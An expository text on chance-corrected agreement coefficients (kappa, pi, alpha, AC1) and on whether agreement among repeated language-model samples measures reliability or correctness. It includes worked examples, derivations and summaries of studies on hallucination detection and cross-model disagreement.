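Artstein and Poesio show the effect of graded distances with 100 utterances that two people classified as statements, requests for information or checks. The raters disagreed on 12 utterances. If all disagreements count equally, alpha is 0.80. Six of the disagreements were between a request and a check, and if each of these counts as half a disagreement, observed disagreement falls from 0.12 to 0.09. Expected disagreement also falls, from 0.60 to 0.49, because some of the mismatches expected by chance are between requests and checks too. Alpha therefore rises only to 0.82. The choice of distance is often debatable, and it changes alpha even when the labels stay the same.

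Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, proposed alpha as the standard measure because it works with any number of observers, any type of scale and any sample size, with or without missing data. These are arguments for its flexibility. Alpha defines chance in almost the same way as Scott's pi, so the objections to pi apply equally to alpha.

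### Gwet's AC1: chance only where raters guess

In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) assumes that a rater either knows the right label or guesses, and that two raters agree by chance only if at least one of them is guessing. Gwet argues that pi and kappa calculate chance agreement as though every label might be a guess.

P_e is then the probability that someone guesses, multiplied by the probability of agreement when someone does. With two labels, Gwet takes the latter to be 1/2. Nobody can observe the former, so Gwet approximates it by how evenly the labels are spread. If p is the pooled share of "yes", the variance of a label is p(1 − p). This is largest, at 1/4, when the raters use both labels equally often, as they would if they guessed every time by flipping a coin. The variance divided by its maximum is 4p(1 − p), and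 multiplying by 1/2 gives

P_e = 2p(1 − p).

In the example, 4 × 0.95 × 0.05 is 0.19, which implies guessing on 19% of the claims. Half of these guesses would produce agreement, so P_e is 0.095 and AC1 is 0.89.

Tian and colleagues point out that AC1's chance agreement, 2p(1 − p), is the probability that two independent raters who choose labels at the pooled rates would *disagree*. With two labels, it is therefore exactly one minus Scott's chance agreement (here 0.095 and 0.905). The two are equal when the labels are evenly balanced. As one label becomes more common than the other, AC1's value falls and Scott's rises.

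The weak step in AC1 is inferring guessing from balanced labels. If half of the 100 claims were false and both runs labelled nearly all of them correctly, 4p(1 − p) would be close to 1, implying that the runs guessed on almost every claim. In Gwet's own analysis, AC1 underestimates reliability most when about half of the units belong in each category.

### High agreement and low kappa

The gap between AC1 and the kappa family depends on how common each label is. In all three rows below, two runs agree on 90 of 100 claims and disagree on the other ten, five in each direction.

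| Both "yes" | Split | Both "no" | S | Pi and kappa | Alpha | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.05 | −0.05 | 0.89 |
| 85 | 10 | 5 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.88 |
| 45 | 10 | 45 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

Feinstein and Cicchetti described this behaviour in 1990 as the paradox of high agreement with low kappa, and statisticians also call it the prevalence problem. Gwet gives a similar case in which two raters agree on 118 of 125 people (94%), but pi is −0.03. Gwet considers such a value counterintuitive and hard to justify.

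Gwet also makes a mathematical argument. If two raters are each right with a fixed probability, whatever the true category, and their errors are independent, their observed agreement stays the same however common the trait is. But pi is highest when half of the population has the trait, and it falls to zero or below when everyone or no one has it. The same two raters would look reliable in one clinic and unreliable in another because the patients differ.

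Artstein and Poesio accept the arithmetic but defend the low values. In their view, reliability means being able to tell categories apart, and when one category dominates, indiscriminate labelling also produces high agreement. The real test is whether raters agree on the rare label. If ε is half the share of units on which two raters split, and δ is the share to which both give the rare label, then pi is

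δ/(δ + ε) − ε/[1 − (δ + ε)].

The last term is small when both shares are small, so pi is roughly the proportion of one rater's rare labels that the other rater matches. In the original example, each run labelled five claims "no", and the other run matched none of those labels. In the table's second row, each run labelled ten claims "no", the other run matched five of those labels, and pi rose to 0.44.

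Most labels can be correct even when the coefficient is low. Artstein and Poesio calculate that if 95% of units belong to one category and two raters label at random in that proportion, both will correctly assign the common label to at least 85.7% of all units. Kappa is 0 because the raters' labels carry no information about which units are the exceptions.

Krippendorff replies in *Agreement and Information in the Reliability of Coding* (2011) that when labels hardly vary, the data provide little information about reliability. The paper offers two measures of that information to accompany alpha, much as statistical power accompanies a significance test. Artstein and Poesio report that Krippendorff also recommends that each category occur often enough to produce at least five agreements by chance. In the 100-claim example, the expected number for "no" is 100 × 0.05², or 0.25, so a study would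 need 2,000 claims to reach five.

The example supports this point about information, because two very different pairs of runs would produce almost the same table. Suppose each run ignores the claims and answers "yes" at random 95% of the time. On average, both runs will answer "yes" to 90.25 of the 100 claims, they will split on 9.5, and both will answer "no" to 0.25. Now suppose that all 100 claims are true, and that each run recognizes 90% of them and flips a fair coin for the rest. Each run again answers "yes" with probability 0.95, independently for every claim, so the expected table is identical.

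For this table, pi is 0 and AC1 is 0.895. By Gwet's definition, 0.895 is exactly right if the runs recognize most of the claims, but far too high if they ignore them. Zero is accurate if the runs ignore the claims, but it makes runs that recognize most of them look useless. The table alone cannot distinguish the two cases, so choosing a coefficient means assuming which case is more likely. Adding claims known to be false would distinguish them, because runs that recognize most claims would start to agree on "no".

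Cicchetti and Feinstein suggested the simpler remedy of reporting agreement separately for each label. Tian and colleagues give the formula for "yes" as twice the number of items both raters labeled "yes", divided by the total number of "yes" labels from both raters. In the example this is 180/190, or 0.95, and for "no" it is 0/10, or 0. These two figures describe the raters' agreement better than any of the five coefficients.

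The dispute is partly over what "reliability" should mean. *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* (2024), which sides with the critics, recounts a published exchange in which Krippendorff acknowledged that alpha does not measure agreement between coders. The critics took this as an admission that alpha does not measure reliability as most researchers understand it. His statement is also consistent with the view that agreement is only evidence for reliability, and that the strength of that evidence depends on how much the labels vary.

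### Tests against a known answer

Researchers have tested these coefficients by simulating raters whose reliability they know. Gwet simulated two raters who guess at fixed rates and are otherwise always right, with 95% of units in one category. When both guessed 5% of the time, pi and kappa fell short of the true value by 32% to 40% on average, S by 4% to 5%, and AC1 by less than 1%. When one rater guessed 20% of the time, the shortfall was about 60% for pi and kappa, 12% for S, and at most about 2% for AC1.

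These results favour AC1, but the simulated raters behave exactly as its derivation assumes, and the true value is the quantity AC1 approximates. The simulation also supports Krippendorff's warning about skewed data. With 20 units and both raters guessing 5% of the time, the standard deviation of pi across simulated studies was about 0.4 (variance 0.158). With 100 units it was still about 0.16, compared with less than 0.03 for AC1.

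Other simulations have favored other coefficients, and the ranking seems to depend heavily on the benchmark. In a simulation described by Tian and colleagues, Grant, Button and Snook judged coefficients by how well they tracked the raters' ability to detect whether a trait was present. They endorsed Cohen's kappa and the phi coefficient, a correlation between two yes/no variables. Xu and Lorber applied three qualitative criteria and preferred S, followed by AC1.

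Tian and colleagues also object that all of these simulations treat the two raters as independent. Raters with similar training may find the same cases difficult and make the same mistakes, which produces agreement that comes from neither knowledge nor chance. Their own framework has seven parameters, including separate correlations for when the raters are uncertain and when they are right.

In a controlled experiment from 2022, which *Liberal-Conservative Hierachies of Reliability Estimators* also discusses, more than 300 people judged the lengths of bars online. The researchers assembled the judgements into 384 sessions of 100 pairs each. They set the lengths so that raters would guess only between the longest bar and the next longest. Such guesses should produce as many agreements on the right bar as on the wrong one, so the researchers took chance agreement to be twice the number of agreements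 on the wrong bar. They subtracted this from observed agreement to get the true reliability of each session.

| Measure | Share of variation in true reliability explained |
|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.84 |
| AC1 | 0.72 |
| S | 0.69 |
| Pi, kappa and alpha | 0.31 |

True reliability averaged 0.56. Raw agreement overestimated it at 0.69, while pi, kappa and alpha underestimated it at about 0.24. These three coefficients fell from about 0.37 in sessions with an even split to about 0.04 in sessions with a 99-to-1 split, although the split had almost no effect on true reliability. Chance agreement depended on how hard the bars were to tell apart, which none of the formulas takes into account.

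The experiment is strong evidence that correcting for chance does not always improve on raw agreement. But its definition of true reliability is the share of agreement that does not come from guessing. Someone who defines reliability as the ability to tell categories apart would not expect alpha to track that share, and would say that a 99-to-1 session has too few rare cases to test reliability. The task was also simple and visual, with two raters per session, and people comparing bars may guess quite differently from a language model that lacks a fact.

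### Where the customary cut-offs come from

Researchers often compare their coefficients with a fixed scale. The best-known one in medicine is Landis and Koch's from 1977. It labels negative kappa values "poor" and divides positive values into steps of 0.2, called "slight", "fair", "moderate", "substantial" and, above 0.8, "almost perfect". Artstein and Poesio note that the scale resembles the conventions for correlation coefficients.

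Computational linguists mostly follow a stricter rule from Krippendorff's 1980 textbook on content analysis. Under this rule, values above 0.8 are good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 are enough for tentative conclusions. The rule spread through an influential 1996 article by Carletta. Krippendorff had proposed the lower limit cautiously, and in 2004 he called even 0.8 "a pretty low standard". Neuendorf compared several proposals in a 2002 textbook and concluded that everyone would accept 0.90 and most people would accept 0.80, but that there was great disagreement about lower values.

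None of these numbers comes from calculating how much harm a given level of disagreement does. Artstein and Poesio call the choice of an adequate level of agreement "little more than a black art", and a decade of experience in their field had not settled it. The right level also depends on how the labels will be used. In simulations by Reidsma and Carletta, machine-learning systems could learn from very noisy labels if the disagreements had no pattern, but struggled with more reliable labels if the disagreements followed one.

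Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) applied the cut-offs in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*. Four psychology students rated the replies of fifteen language models to a simulated user who gradually develops psychosis. The ratings of how clearly each model recognized the problem had an alpha of 0.761, and the researchers kept them. The ratings of whether a model had told the user to end the conversation and seek professional help had an alpha of 0.17, so the researchers did not use them and had the replies coded again under stricter definitions.

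Two coders then checked a fifth of these replies. They agreed on 95.3% under one definition (kappa 0.90) and 83.7% under the other (kappa 0.68). Both results imply a chance agreement of about one half, so each percentage point of lost agreement lowered kappa by about 0.02. In every disagreement, the second coder applied the stricter code. The coders therefore used the codes at different rates, which raises Cohen's kappa above Scott's pi. For the second definition, pi is about 0.67, which is at Krippendorff's lower limit.

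Coefficients can differ by far more than this. On the Landis and Koch scale, the two runs that labelled 100 claims have "almost perfect" agreement by AC1 but "poor" agreement by kappa. A cut-off therefore means little without a named coefficient and a description of how the labels are distributed.

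## Whether samples from one model count as raters

Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and the other coefficients are calculated from a table of labels from several raters. They can also be calculated from ten answers from one language model, but the meaning of the result depends on how far those answers behave like raters. Krippendorff allows raters to be people or measuring instruments, and intends alpha for comparing the results of at least two methods that each describe the same items, whereas ten samples from one model are ten uses of a single method.

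### Raters without identities

In a study with human raters, rater 3 is usually the same person throughout and may be stricter than the others on every unit, whereas the number in "sample 3" only gives the sample's position in a file. All the samples for a question come from the same probability distribution, so any of them could equally well have come first. Statisticians call such observations exchangeable.

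A coefficient for exchangeable samples should not depend on the order of the samples within a question. Fleiss' kappa and alpha meet this requirement because they use only the number of samples with each label. Cohen's kappa can change with the order, and in the earlier example of 100 claims it rose from −0.05 to 0 when the first run gave the "yes" in all ten splits instead of five. Such an imbalance between human raters would mean that one of them says "yes" more readily, but between samples it reflects only the order in which a program saved the answers. Pooled label frequencies therefore suit samples better than separate frequencies for each rater.

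Runs can be identified as separate raters when they differ in something fixed, such as the model or the wording of the prompt. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of reliability: between models, between prompts, and between samples from one model with one prompt. Only samples that share both a model and a prompt are exchangeable. In the paper's demonstrations, small design choices such as the phrasing of a prompt or the choice of model shifted results by 12 to 85 percentage points. Ten samples from a single model and prompt cannot be used to measure any of that variation.

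### Independent draws with shared errors

Human raters have to work separately, because agreement reached by discussion reveals little about the labelling scheme. Samples meet this requirement better than people do. The model generates each sample from the same prompt without access to the others, so the samples are statistically independent once the model, prompt and settings are fixed.

Samples drawn independently from one model can still be wrong on the same questions. Izzard and colleagues point out that the wisdom of crowds depends on different estimators making unrelated errors, whereas samples share one model's parameters, training data and decoding process. Suppose that samples are drawn independently and 70% of them are right. If each sample has a 70% chance of being right on every question, a majority of eleven samples will be right on about 92% of the questions. If the model instead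 always gets 70% of the questions right and the other 30% wrong, the majority will be right on 70% of them, however many samples are drawn.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a shared bias unrelated to knowledge. Ding gave GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini 48 four-option science questions, with the options in their original order and in two shuffled orders, and drew 50 samples per question for each order. Both models chose option D only about 15% of the time, whichever answer was there. The content of the majority answer stayed the same across all the orders on only 35% of the questions for GPT-4.1 mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Samples that all see the options in one order can therefore agree on a letter partly because of its position.

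Shared errors also limit what we can predict from agreement. The raters in a human study represent a wider population, so high agreement suggests that other people with the same training would give similar labels. High agreement among samples from one model suggests only that the same model, with the same prompt and settings, would keep giving similar answers.

### One rater tested repeatedly

Reliability researchers distinguish inter-rater reliability, the agreement between different raters, from intra-rater reliability, the agreement of one rater with their own earlier labels. Agreement among repeated samples from one model is a form of intra-rater reliability. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Rieser and Hovy, 2023) describes intra-rater agreement as a measure of consistency over time and observes that language researchers rarely, if ever, report it for human labellers.

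Consistency is in one respect easier to test in a model than in a person, because a person may remember the first answer and repeat it. But samples drawn within a minute of each other do not test consistency over time, since the provider may later change the model.

In *Intercoder Agreement with ATLAS.ti*, Krippendorff ranks three kinds of evidence. The weakest is stability, which is one rater's consistency when the test is repeated. Agreement between raters (replicability) is stronger, and accuracy, which is correspondence with a trusted standard, is the strongest. The ranking follows from the errors each test can expose. Repeating the test with one rater exposes only inconsistency. A second rater can also expose the first one's personal prejudices, and a trusted standard can also expose prejudices that all the raters share. Agreement among samples from one model is a form of stability,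 so it is the weakest kind of evidence. It shows whether the labels are repeatable, not whether they are right (validity).

Repeated runs of one model can agree with each other much more than different models do. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) used language models as judges to score how misaligned other models' answers were. One judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored the same material three times at temperature 0 and gave 94% of the items the same score every time. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of variance in the scores that comes from differences between items, was 0.977. Between judges, alpha was only 0.627. The two coefficients are not strictly comparable, but someone who saw only the repeated runs would have greatly overestimated how well another judge would reproduce the scores.

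### What kappa estimates when samples are interchangeable

Agreement among samples still measures something definite. Let p_ij be the probability that the model gives label j to question i, and let q_j be the mean of p_ij over all the questions. Two samples on question i match with probability Σ_j p_ij², so observed agreement P_o estimates the mean of this sum over the questions. Fleiss' chance agreement P_e estimates Σ_j q_j². For each label, the mean of p_ij² minus q_j² is the variance of p_ij across questions, which gives

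P_o − P_e = Σ_j Var(p_ij) and 1 − P_e = Σ_j q_j(1 − q_j).

The term q_j(1 − q_j) is the total variance of a variable that equals 1 if a random sample on a random question has label j, and 0 otherwise. Kappa is the ratio of the two sums:

kappa = Σ_j Var(p_ij) / Σ_j q_j(1 − q_j).

Chance-corrected agreement estimates the share of all variation in the labels that comes from differences between questions. The rest comes from differences between samples on the same question. The estimate is slightly biased when there are few questions.

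Here are three imaginary models answering yes/no questions.

| Probability of "yes" | P_o | P_e | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 on every question | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 0.9 on half the questions, 0.1 on the rest | 0.82 | 0.50 | 0.64 |
| 1 on half the questions, 0 on the rest | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1 |

The first two models' answers vary equally on each question, so pairwise dispersion is the same for both. Their kappas differ because the first model's answers do not depend on the question. But kappa is calculated without the correct answers, so the third model's kappa would still be 1 if it reversed every answer and its score fell from perfect to zero.

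Alpha has the same interpretation, apart from its small-sample correction. *krippendorffsalpha*, which describes a software package for computing alpha, links a special case of the coefficient to one-way analysis of variance. That model has a term for the unit but none for the rater, as exchangeable samples require.

### Repeated runs of model judges and coders

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, applied alpha to this design and called the result intra-rater reliability. They had three models judge the same texts in three separate runs, with identical prompts and settings and a temperature of 0.6. In SummaC, a collection of about 5,200 test summaries, the models judged whether each summary was factually consistent with its source. In MT-Bench, they chose the better of two chatbots' conversations or declared a tie.

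Haldar and Hockenmaier also compared the SummaC labels with human labels. The last three columns give balanced accuracy in per cent, which is the mean of the accuracy on consistent summaries and the accuracy on inconsistent ones.

| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | One run | Majority of three | No sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1 | 61.4 | 58.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8 | 72.3 | 69.3 |
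| Qwen3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4 | 80.6 | 79.2 |

None of the alphas reaches the customary threshold of 0.8. Even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. Worked examples in the prompt, instructions to reason step by step, and extra runs all left the SummaC figures almost unchanged. The variance formula predicts this for extra runs because it does not include the number of samples, so more runs make the estimate steadier without raising or lowering it.

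The last column shows the difference between reliability and validity. With sampling switched off, a judge agrees perfectly with itself, but none of the three became more accurate. Haldar and Hockenmaier conclude that accuracy falls, but the drops are no larger than one standard deviation across ordinary runs. The gains from a majority vote are clearer.

In a third benchmark, SummEval, raters score four qualities of a summary from 1 to 5. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 repeated their own ratings well for coherence and factual consistency but poorly for fluency. Haldar and Hockenmaier remark that the models agreed with themselves more than human judges agreed with each other. This compares intra-rater reliability with inter-rater reliability, and people might also agree with themselves more than with others. The benchmarks contain no repeated ratings by the same person, which Haldar and Hockenmaier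 recommend collecting.

Social scientists have proposed a similar check for models that code texts. Lin and Zhang (2025), in *The Risks of Using Large Language Models for Text Annotation*, recommend running a prompt at least 25 times on a trial set, treating each run as a separate rater and reporting the intraclass correlation. When they tried this with GPT-4 on 200 newspaper articles about protests, the correlation was 0.934 for whether police were present and 0.518 for the size of the protest on a six-point scale. They call this inter-rater consistency, although all 25 runs used the same model and prompt.

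The police figure shows that repeatability can reveal little about errors. With a correlation of 0.934, differences between runs on the same article account for 6.6% of the variance. A yes/no label has a variance of at most 0.25, and the probability that two runs disagree is twice the variance between runs, so any two runs should differ on at most about 3% of the articles. But GPT-4 matched the human coding of police presence only about 84% of the time in Lin and Zhang's wider comparison. If the 200 articles were typical, most of the mismatches must have recurred across runs. Some of them may be mistakes by the human coders.

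### Errors that repeat

A model that gives the same wrong answer every time scores perfect agreement. Correcting for chance does not help, because a chance-corrected coefficient is also 1 at full agreement, whether the answers are right or wrong.

Such errors are common. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call an error self-consistent if 15 samples at temperature 0.5 all have the same meaning as the model's wrong greedy answer. They counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On science questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. A temperature of 0.5 makes agreement more likely, so some of these errors would probably vary at temperature 1.

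Tan and colleagues then tested semantic entropy on the two kinds of error separately, using four models and two sets of questions. The AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 for errors that varied, but between 0.36 and 0.54 for self-consistent ones. The second result is almost true by definition, because count-based entropy is 0 when all the samples agree, and no correct answer can score lower. At best, these errors tie with every correct answer, which gives an AUROC of 0.5. The few values above 0.5 must come from something other than those counts, such as token probabilities or a new set of samples.

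*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports a similar failure among answers that a model gave a probability of at least 0.95. Self-consistency, the share of samples that match the majority, separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.535 for Mistral-7B and 0.516 for Qwen-8B. Low figures are expected here, because selecting only confident answers leaves little disagreement to measure. The entropy of the final layer's token probabilities did better on the same answers, at 0.686 and 0.732, so the models' outputs contained some information about correctness that the sampled answers did not.

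In Ding's main study, samples often agreed on a wrong answer. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course wrote their own prompts and each drew 50 samples per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of the cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those. On 28% of the questions, the model was confidently wrong for every participant who tried them. GPT-4.1 answered without writing out its reasoning. When GPT-4.1 mini reasoned step by step, its error rate at the same level of agreement fell from 39% to 28%. Ding warns that a few questions appear to be ambiguous or have a wrong answer key.

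The usual reply is that agreement among samples is meant to detect only confabulations, and Farquhar and colleagues limited semantic entropy to these from the start. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, similarly distinguish ignorance from confident error and say that a model's uncertainty can reveal only ignorance.

When a question has only one right answer, disagreement among a model's samples proves that some are wrong, but agreement does not prove that they are right. If ten samples split 7 to 3, at least three are wrong, whereas ten matching samples could all be right or all be wrong.

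This defence makes the claim true by narrowing it. If confabulations are defined as errors that vary, their variation follows from the definition, and the test is whether correct answers vary less. Tan and colleagues' figures of 0.82 to 0.92 suggest that they do. But a user who sees ten matching answers does not know which kind of error to worry about, and if the errors that larger models avoid are mostly the ones that vary, this method will miss a growing share of those that remain. That share limits how many errors any detector can catch if it relies only on one model's samples.

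### Disagreement with a second model

One response is to add a different model as a rater. *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification* (Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's samples with each other and with samples from other models. If each answer has a single label, the first comparison gives the familiar dispersion, 1 − Σp_j². The second gives 1 − Σp_j r_j, where r_j is the average share of label j among the other models' answers. Separate label frequencies make sense here, as they do in Cohen's kappa, because each model remains the same rater across questions.

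Gorbett and Jana use the example of a model that confidently gives 1942 as the year the United States entered World War II. If all its samples give 1942 and all the other models' samples give 1941, dispersion within the model is 0 and disagreement between models is 1. Hamidieh and colleagues call the difference between these two quantities epistemic uncertainty, meaning uncertainty about whether this is the right model to trust. They call the disagreement between models total uncertainty and use it as their main score. Their versions of these quantities use graded similarity instead of exact labels.

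The tests covered ten tasks and five models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, with two samples from each model instead of ten from one, keeping the total at ten. Average AUROC rose on every task, including by 0.15 on HotpotQA and 0.13 on German-to-English translation. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, it rose from 0.59 to 0.70. Among the 5% of answers with the least dispersion, where dispersion alone gives no warning, wrong answers had noticeably higher epistemic uncertainty than right ones.

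The improvement was small where several answers are acceptable, because two good answers can look like disagreement. It also depended on how a system used the score. If the system declined to answer the most uncertain fifth of the questions, accuracy on the rest of HotpotQA was 69.2% with total uncertainty and 66.2% with the model's own dispersion. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, accuracy was 73.0% with total uncertainty and 75.0% with the model's own dispersion.

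Gorbett and Jana calculate how improbable the tokens of one model's answer are under a second model, which requires no repeated samples. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, this score had a mean AUROC of 0.73, against 0.59 for the first model's own token entropy. On the trivia questions of TriviaQA, the first model's own uncertainty was sometimes a better signal. Gorbett and Jana acknowledge that semantic entropy and a direct comparison of two models' answers achieve higher AUROCs but require much more computation.

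All of these methods depend on different models making different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the self-consistent errors of Qwen2.5 14B. They trained a classifier on the internal states of both the answering model and a second model reading the answer, which improved detection of self-consistent errors for all four models they tested. Unlike the other two methods, this one needs training answers already marked right or wrong.

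Ding found more overlap. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 both missed 15 of 46 GPQA questions, and they chose the same wrong option on ten of them. Given how often each model chose each wrong option, they would match by chance 31% of the time. Corrected for chance as in kappa, their agreement on wrong answers is about 0.5. The corrected figure is also about 0.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and about 0.3 for Claude Opus 4.7, although the Opus result rests on 12 questions and could be due to chance.

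The two studies measured overlap differently. Tan and colleagues counted all of one model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions the other model answered correctly, whereas Ding counted only questions that both models missed. Multiple-choice questions also leave only three wrong options on which models can agree. GPT-4.1 and all three Claude models missed six of Ding's 46 questions, and on one of these every model chose D although the answer key gives B. Either the key is wrong, or checking one model's answer against the other three would have made an error look more reliable.

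## What chance agreement means for a single model

Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha give one figure for a whole table of labels. Hallucination detection needs a score for each question, so that a system can pick out the answers most likely to be wrong. The obvious way to get one from kappa is to put the agreement on a single question, P_i, in place of the mean P_o:

κ_i = (P_i − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

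Calculating P_e then requires choosing a set of labels, whose distribution statisticians call the reference distribution. Four short derivations from the definitions show that some natural choices do not change the ranking of questions.

### Derivation 1: a question cannot supply its own baseline

Suppose P_e comes from the same m samples as P_i. Let s be the sum of the squared label shares, Σ(n_j/m)². Fleiss' formula gives P_e = s. Observed agreement leaves out the pairing of each sample with itself, so it is slightly lower:

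P_i = (ms − 1) / (m − 1).

Subtracting P_e gives

P_i − P_e = [ms − 1 − (m − 1)s] / (m − 1) = −(1 − s) / (m − 1),

and dividing by 1 − P_e, which is 1 − s, leaves

κ_i = −1 / (m − 1).

The score no longer depends on how the samples are divided among answers. With ten samples, it is −0.11 for a 9/1 split, a 5/5 split or ten different answers.

Alpha is no more informative for a table with only one row. Expected disagreement averages over the same pairs as observed disagreement, so alpha is 1 − 1 = 0, even with graded distances. When all the samples agree, both coefficients become 0/0 and are undefined.

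With only one unit, we cannot tell whether the labels depend on it. A larger table has a similar problem if all its labels are the same, because kappa is then undefined. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026) calculates Fleiss' kappa over three repeated runs for many combinations of model and task design, and gives a median only for the 166 cells where kappa is defined.

### Derivation 2: one pooled baseline leaves the ranking unchanged

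Now suppose that P_e comes from the labels of the whole dataset, as Fleiss intended. The score can be rewritten as

κ_i = P_i × 1/(1 − P_e) − P_e/(1 − P_e).

Both fractions are the same for every question, and the first is positive, so the corrected score is an increasing linear function of raw agreement and the AUROC does not change. For the earlier table of three multiple-choice questions, P_e is 0.43, and the correction changes agreement of 0.53, 1.00 and 0.27 to 0.18, 1.00 and −0.28. The same holds for alpha, because its score for a question is 1 minus the ratio of the mean distance between that question's samples to a constant.

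The correction does change the scale, and the new scale depends on the other questions in the dataset. A question with raw agreement of 0.6 scores 0.30 in a dataset where P_e is 0.43 but 0.56 in one where P_e is 0.10. A rule that accepts answers with a corrected score of at least 0.8 requires raw agreement of at least 0.89 in the first dataset and 0.82 in the second, even though the model's answers to the question are the same in both.

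If every question has the same number of samples, the mean of the κ_i is Fleiss' kappa. A pooled baseline therefore suits studies that report one figure per model or condition. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026), for example, has one audio language model answer the same multiple-choice items under different versions of a variable, and uses Fleiss' kappa over the letters A to D to summarize how stable its answers are.

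### Derivation 3: for open questions the pooled baseline vanishes

Suppose a dataset has N open questions and no two of them share an answer. A label that makes up n_ij/m of the samples on its own question makes up only n_ij/(Nm) of the table. The pooled baseline is then

P_e = Σ_i Σ_j [n_ij/(Nm)]² = (1/N²) Σ_i s_i,

where s_i is the sum of squared label shares on question i. No s_i can exceed 1, so P_e is at most 1/N. With 1,000 questions it is at most 0.001, and correcting a raw agreement of 0.6 lowers it by no more than 0.0004.

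Two studies of other problems reach similar conclusions. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) note in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that the probability of independent models agreeing by chance approaches zero when answers are unconstrained. In *Estimating Agreement by Chance for Sequence Annotation*, Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024) consider annotators who mark stretches of text, such as names. Their model of chance places each annotator's marks at random while keeping their number and length. They prove that chance agreement becomes negligible if the text is long and the marks are sparse.

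A pooled baseline near zero shows only that different questions get different answers, so the model may still repeat the same guess on any one question. In the "DEEPSEEK" example from Kalai and colleagues, at least 44% of the pairs of answers matched, although every answer was wrong. In a large pool of open questions with no shared answers, nearly all of that agreement would count as beyond chance.

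Real datasets contain some shared answers, such as "the United States", "1945" or "I don't know". They raise P_e only a little unless they are very common. If a tenth of all samples are refusals with the same label, they add 0.01 to P_e.

### Derivation 4: only a varying baseline can reorder questions

Let each question have its own baseline, e_i. The score becomes

κ_i = 1 − (1 − P_i) / (1 − e_i),

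so the correction ranks questions by their pairwise dispersion divided by the dispersion expected by chance. Two questions with the same baseline keep their order, but two with different baselines may swap. If chance means an even draw from k options, e_i is 1/k, and a raw agreement of 0.6 can have quite different scores.

| Options | Baseline | Corrected score for raw agreement of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
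| 2 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Open | 0 | 0.60 |

A yes/no question would need raw agreement of 0.78 to score as well as the ten-option question does with 0.6.

This is the only way chance correction can improve the AUROC, and its effect is limited. If every question in a benchmark has four options, correcting with an even-draw baseline does not change the AUROC. If half of the questions are yes/no and half are open, and errors are equally common in both halves, only half of the pairs of one wrong and one right answer combine the two question types. Correction cannot change the order within the other pairs.

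Chance correction doesn't change the score of unanimous answers, which is 1 for any baseline below 1. Five matching samples therefore score the same on a yes/no question as on a ten-option question, although a model choosing uniformly at random would produce them once in 16 attempts on the yes/no question and once in 10,000 on the ten-option question. Models whose samples usually match will have many questions tied at 1.

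Researchers can sometimes equalize the baselines instead of correcting for them. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared people and models on image questions from ten benchmarks. The questions had two to five options, so random guessing would score between 20% and 50%. They reduced each question to the correct answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer, so that guessing would score 50% on every benchmark. This requires knowing the correct answer, so someone trying to detect made-up answers cannot do it.

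### An even draw from the options

The baseline 1/k depends only on the format of the question, which is why Izzard and colleagues could build it into their food database. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, use it to compare twelve tests of whether a model accepts its own work. In each test, a model produces something with a given property, such as an example of a concept, and then judges whether its output has that property. They set chance at 1/2 for the ten tests with yes/no judgements, and at 1/4 and 1/5 for the other two, which are based on multiple-choice questions.

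Ten models had to recognize that explanations they had deliberately left incomplete were incomplete. The raw agreement rate across the models was 0.46. The baseline for this test is 1/2, so the corrected score is −0.08, slightly worse than coin flips. The same raw rate on the test with a baseline of 1/4 would have given +0.28.

But correcting for an even draw doesn't account for a model's preference for one answer. In all ten yes/no tests, "yes" is the reply that counts as consistent, so a model that said "yes" to everything would get a perfect corrected score on each test. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that more work is needed to separate this tendency from real consistency. The tendency complicates their finding that the more consistent models repeated more of the medical mistakes physicians had identified, because some of the measured consistency may be readiness to say "yes".

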